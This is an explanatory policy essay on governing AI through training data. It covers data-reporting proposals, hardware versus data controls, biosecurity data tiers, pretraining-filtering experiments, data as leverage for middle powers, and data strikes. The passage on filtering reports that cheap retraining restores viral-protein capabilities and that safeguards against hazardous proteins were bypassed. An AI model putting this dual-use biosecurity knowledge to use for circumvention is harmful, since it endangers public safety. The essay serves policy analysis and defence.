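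The EU and, since January 2026, California require developers to publish summaries of their training data. These summaries give the public only a broad description, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues want an evaluator to see the datasets themselves. They modelled their size threshold for reporting on a California bill, SB 1047, which they cite as existing regulation, although the state's governor had vetoed it in September 2024.

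The US National Security Agency helped publish advice on securing AI data in May 2025. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) recommends that companies also check the security of their data suppliers, and warns that encryption and access controls won't stop someone from planting harmful examples in training data. In April 2025, a Justice Department rule began barring US companies from selling bulk genomic, health and other sensitive data to buyers linked to China and five other countries. Sellers therefore must know who their customers are, but the rule doesn't restrict sales to an ordinary American AI developer.

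*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that China requires training data to come from lawful sources. That rule dates from 2023, and a lawful source can still contain dangerous material. The paper also reports that Anthropic has promised to check internally for training data that conflicts with its published principles, once its models can automate research to a certain degree. Outsiders could not verify the result.

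Canary tokens seem the weakest of the five proposals because a reckless developer can delete the tokens and keep the text, though a careful one can search for them and discard the marked documents. The regulator would also have a list of markers for dangerous documents, which would be useful to anyone who stole it. Customer checks can't cover a dataset that anyone can download for free.

Hausenloy and colleagues would introduce the measures in three phases. The first would use canary tokens to reveal how much unauthorised use occurs, and the second would add reporting and customer checks. The third would require filtering and stronger security, but only if necessary. This order delays filtering, which now has the best experimental support of the five measures.

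They also hope that a shortage of data will give governments a way to slow the growth of AI models, and say that data needs rise roughly in line with computing power. The research they cite, by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, found a slower increase. The computation needed for training is roughly

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers get the best results by increasing N and D in equal proportion. C then grows with the square of D, so D grows with the square root of C. A developer with 100 times as much computing power needs about 10 times as much text, not 100 times.

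### Data compared with computing hardware

Governments have more experience of controlling AI chips. The US, for example, has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates hardware and data on four properties that make something easier to govern:

| Property | Computing hardware | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low |
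| Excludability | High | Medium |
| Measurability | High | Medium |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low |

A cluster of 20,000 advanced chips uses more than 25 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed, but they can learn little about how useful or dangerous a dataset is from its size. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The owner of a chip can also disconnect a user at any time, but nobody can take back a dataset that a user has copied.

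The ratings for data are averages across very different cases. An article that has been on an open website for years is almost impossible to withhold. A laboratory's unpublished measurements have one holder and may have no copies, so they are much closer to hardware in how easily they can be withheld.

Hardware controls are evaded too. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of controlled chips get past US export rules each year. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. Still, a smuggled chip can serve only one developer at a time, unlike a smuggled dataset, which can be copied for every developer who wants it.

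The main weakness of hardware controls is that they reveal little about what a model is learning. A company's use of computing power can show that it is training a model, but not what data it is using, so *The Conscience Fallacy* argues that governments need controls on both hardware and data.

A 2023 US executive order set reporting rules based on both the amount of computation used to train a model and the type of data. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the models were trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

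### Hazardous biological data

Restricting data is most plausible where a small amount of specialised material could give a model a dangerous capability. For example, measurements of how changes to a virus affect its behaviour come from costly experiments that require expertise. A government can still decide who gets access to these measurements before a laboratory publishes them.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data:

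- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.
- At level 1, holders keep records of who uses the data.
- At level 2, they also verify users' identities.
- At level 3, they approve each use.
- At level 4, they screen users in advance. This level covers information about changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous.

At the top two levels, researchers could use the data only inside a secure environment. For the most hazardous material, they also couldn't take the trained model out of that environment. A model retains what it learned from the data, so guarding the data would achieve little if anyone could download the model.

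An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. Researchers would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal. The proposal includes these protections partly because of problems at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH committees can take months to consider requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary.

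The proposal has influential support but had not become policy by the summer of 2026. Pannu (2025), one of its co-authors, recommended in testimony to Congress that the White House science office draw up a framework for biological data controls. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in Science, called for restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and for open access in almost every other field. In August, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) were still making recommendations on the subject in the Harvard report *Deterrence by Resilience*.

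For now, developers decide for themselves what to leave out of training data. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data was risky, so some were making their best guess. *BioTIER* (2026) offers a possible starting point by identifying a tiny set of the most dangerous topics for developers to exclude from training, and a larger set that models could discuss only with verified scientists.

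#### Experiments with filtered data

Two sets of experiments support the first premise, that models need particular data to learn particular skills. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to hazardous biology from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of documents. The models learned much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

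Restoring the missing knowledge also took more than ten times as much retraining as undoing safeguards that developers add to finished models. But the models could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects less against information that is already on the web.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests on models that learn patterns in proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. As models trained without viral proteins grew, they improved only about a third as much as usual at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

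Retraining on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $100 in computing time, so anyone with the data could afford to do it. The retraining used at most 1/4,000 of the 10²³-operation threshold in the revoked US reporting rule, so a control based on computing power would have missed it.

This is a serious problem for developers who rely only on filtering, because most of the relevant protein data is already public. The results are more encouraging for controls on new data, because the models did well on a virus family only when their training data included proteins from that family. But both studies used small models, and neither measured whether a model could help someone cause harm.

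#### Limits of the biological case

Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important for giving models dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that models might learn enough from ordinary genetic sequences, many of which are public, in which case the levels they propose would need revision. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers got one protein model to reconstruct known hazardous proteins even though its developers had removed sensitive sequences from its training data. It recommends excluding such data as one safeguard among several.

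Other countries with major biology laboratories would have to adopt similar rules, since data published in one country is available everywhere. These rules might be easier to negotiate than most AI agreements, because no government gains from helping strangers design a pandemic virus.

The proposal would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak. That makes sense, because vaccine researchers need such data immediately. But the release would be permanent, even though the outbreak would end.

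Even with these problems, hazardous biology comes closest to meeting all five premises. The data covers a narrow field, its producers are identifiable, and governments already fund and regulate many of them. Restricting this data also targets a dangerous ability rather than a company or country.

### State-held data and middle powers

Some governments want to use data to bargain for access to AI. Middle powers, such as France, India, Japan and the UK, have large economies but can't build frontier models on their own. They worry that the US or China could cut off their access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* gives an example from June 2026, when a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

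Ukraine has gone furthest in using data as leverage. In March 2026 its defence minister offered Ukrainian companies and allied countries millions of drone videos for training AI. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) explains that partners can train models on the videos but can't take copies. A centre in the defence ministry manages the data and can change or withdraw permission to use it.

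The partners can presumably still use the trained models, so Ukraine's leverage depends on the older videos going out of date. This happens quickly, because both sides keep changing their drones and how they jam them. Steckler and Winter-Levy accept that Ukraine can't credibly threaten to cut off a partner on which it depends. It can, however, make its partners want to keep the relationship going.

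In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, the essayist guywj generalises from this case, arguing that lasting leverage requires both a continuing flow of data and a single institution that controls access. Factory sensors produce a constant flow, but thousands of companies own them, so no government can easily set the terms of access. A fixed archive of genomes has one owner, but that owner loses most of its bargaining power once a developer has trained on the data.

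England's National Health Service (NHS) seems to meet both conditions, since it is a public institution that collects records continuously. But medicine changes more slowly than drone warfare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a medical model and a drone model each earn their developers 100 a year, and that going without new data would cut first-year earnings by 2 for the medical model and 50 for the drone model. Once the developers have trained on the archives, those losses are all the NHS and Ukraine can threaten. guywj makes the same point, that a developer could learn so much from one large training run that losing later updates might not matter for years.

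One solution is to let a model look up records when it needs them instead of training on them. The NHS would keep the data and could refuse later requests. This would give the NHS real power over a company selling software to English hospitals, though much of that power would come from being a large customer. The arrangement would have little effect on a developer that didn't need English patients' records to build its next general-purpose model.

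The EU's European Health Data Space, which became law in 2025, could support such arrangements. It will let public bodies issue permits to use health records for research and AI training in secure environments. Most of these rules apply from 2029.

Scientific data can be a poor bargaining tool because it is often most useful when nobody controls it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was possible because scientists around the world had contributed protein structures to a public collection, the Protein Data Bank. They might have contributed much less if one country had planned to trade access to it for favours.

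A continuing supply of data can therefore give a government some of the bargaining power that a private data holder has, but that power does not necessarily make frontier AI safer. Ukraine is using its data to speed up AI development because it wants military support and better autonomous drones. For countries that depend on a foreign AI provider, Chatham House recommends agreements that guarantee access and state when either side may suspend it. A health service could instead demand that developers accept independent safety tests in exchange for its records. Developers that wanted the records badly enough might agree, but others could refuse.

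### Ordinary web text

Most of the premises don't hold for web text, because developers can replace most individual sources and no small group of holders controls it. A government could order websites in its own country to block training crawlers, but developers could still use foreign sites, archives they had already copied and text that models generate.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that developers could run out of suitable public data between 2026 and 2032. A shortage would make the remaining sources more valuable, but there is little sign yet that one is holding back the leading companies. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models faster than before.

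Public web pages are also a small part of what people write. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* estimates that people produce 150 trillion tokens a day, mostly in private. At that rate, they would write 20 trillion tokens, enough for a training set of that size, in just over three hours. The estimate is very rough, and elsewhere the paper gives a figure for email and instant messages alone that is more than 12 times as large. Even so, private messages clearly contain a huge amount of text.

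Much of that text is on servers belonging to Google, Microsoft and Meta, which also develop AI. Privacy law and their own promises limit what they can do with it. But if a government made public web text scarcer, the data that only these companies hold would become more valuable, and they would have more reason to ask users for permission to train on it.

### Data strikes

Members of the public can also withhold data without waiting for a government. In a data strike, people stop supplying data to a company, or delete what they have already given, until it changes its behaviour. Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against a film recommendation system in 2019 and concluded that they could be effective. Such a system depends on data about its current users' tastes, so its recommendations get worse when many of them stop rating films.

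Language models are less vulnerable to data strikes because they learn from the writing of people who may never use them. A person who stops posting on Reddit withholds future comments, but the old ones remain in existing training sets. Each person's contribution is also tiny. Strikers give up a site they enjoy, while people who don't join also benefit if the strike succeeds, so most people have little reason to join. When Stack Overflow users tried to delete their answers in 2024, the site restored them.

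A strike could do more damage if it involved data that developers need continuously. Chatbot users could refuse to let companies train on their conversations, and doctors or programmers could refuse to grade a model's answers. Experts are better placed to strike than ordinary users because there are fewer of them and many belong to professional bodies. But a developer could still hire experts in another country.

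In the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, writers withheld their labour from film and television studios and won contractual limits on how the studios could use AI. OpenMined describes the strike as a refusal to contribute work to AI systems, but it didn't remove the scripts they had already written. The strike succeeded partly because the studios needed new scripts and the writers had a union, two advantages that most people posting online lack.

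Data strikes can also weaken public institutions. In 2021, the UK government planned to collect patients' records from family doctors in England in a central database. More than a million people opted out of sharing their NHS data in a single month, and the government put the plan on hold. This is encouraging for anyone who wants patients to have a say, but it also means that a government can't use citizens' records as leverage unless those citizens trust it.

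OpenMined proposes a technical way to make data holders' refusals last. The model would keep general skills such as grammar, but facts from a particular source would be stored in a separate section that the source's owner controlled. A medical journal could then let the model use its articles to answer patients' questions but not for advertising, or withdraw the articles after training. Developers would therefore need continuing permission to use the data, even after training on it.

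The idea assumes, without testing, that models can separate knowledge in this way without becoming much worse. Developers would also have to build models that outsiders could partly switch off, which few are likely to do unless a law or a very valuable dataset gives them a reason.

### Costs to research and competition

Restrictions on data can make research harder to check. According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), NIH has pushed scientists to share data partly because leading journals had published results that others couldn't reproduce. If a laboratory claims that its model predicts how a virus will change, other scientists need the data to test the claim. A secure system can let them do this, but only if they get approval and can run the necessary software.

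Secure systems are also expensive, especially for training large models. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest special computing clusters or partnerships with the largest cloud companies. Such partnerships could make Amazon, Google and Microsoft gatekeepers to publicly controlled data, while Google and Microsoft also compete with some of the researchers who need it. Public funding for an independent system would avoid this, and the proposal asks Congress to pay for a platform that small laboratories could use.

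Rules on ordinary training data are more likely to favour large companies. If reporting and customer checks cost $1 million a year, a frontier developer would hardly notice, but a university group might have to stop. Hausenloy and colleagues would exempt smaller developers at first. That exemption is sensible for reporting but would be a mistake for hazardous biological data, because a small group with a modest budget can train or modify a specialised model.

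Requiring developers to prove permission for every document would reduce competition further. It would add to the advantage that paid licensing already gives rich companies with secret datasets, and data holders could charge more once the law had removed free web text as an alternative. This could happen even if none of the text was dangerous.

Governments can also have interests of their own. A defence ministry that wants better weapons, or a health department that wants investment, may be too willing to approve a powerful partner. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that neither scientists nor the agencies that fund them should have the final say over hazardous data. The same reasoning applies to a government that trades data for access to AI, because it would be judging the safety of a deal it expects to benefit from.
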